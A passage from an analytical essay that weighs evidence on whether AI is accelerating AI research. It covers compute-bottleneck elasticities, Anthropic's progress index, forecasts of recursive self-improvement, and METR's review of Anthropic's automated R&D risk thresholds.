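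Davidson's largest change concerns how much improvements in AI add to research labour, but the new figures do not clearly put this effect above the 15 percent threshold. Anthropic's models gained about 29 points in a year on the company's own index, and Cotra thinks its researchers may now need to be about 10 times as productive to sustain the faster pace. If that tenfold increase in productivity all came in one year, and Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch AI's, each point raised productivity by about 8 percent (ln 10 / 29). Research effort would have risen by less, because it also depends on experiments.

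Davidson argues that a doubling driven by extra labour rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck. That seems right for a σ of 0.5, which with equal weights would have capped research output at twice its starting level. But the doubling does not rule out a σ of 0.7, which would put the cap at about five times the starting level. Anthropic's compute was also growing during the year, so the company has not tested what happens when compute stops growing.

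Some of the speed-up may have come from other things that made research more productive, such as gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score had already sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, when AI agents were doing little research.

The faster progress also makes the returns to research harder to measure, because dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives a reliable estimate only when progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns under these conditions as future work.

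Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. These extrapolations assume the strong feedback that the two calibrations are meant to test, but they are still worth taking seriously because forecasters have tended to expect too little progress. In August 2025, experts in a METR pilot study gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. Since ECI points rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, a doubling in the rate of ECI gains is already a large part of that change.

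METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. Anthropic's policy separately defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already reached that level. But this definition measures speed, and a company could meet it with a loop of strength 0.5 if it kept adding chips and staff.
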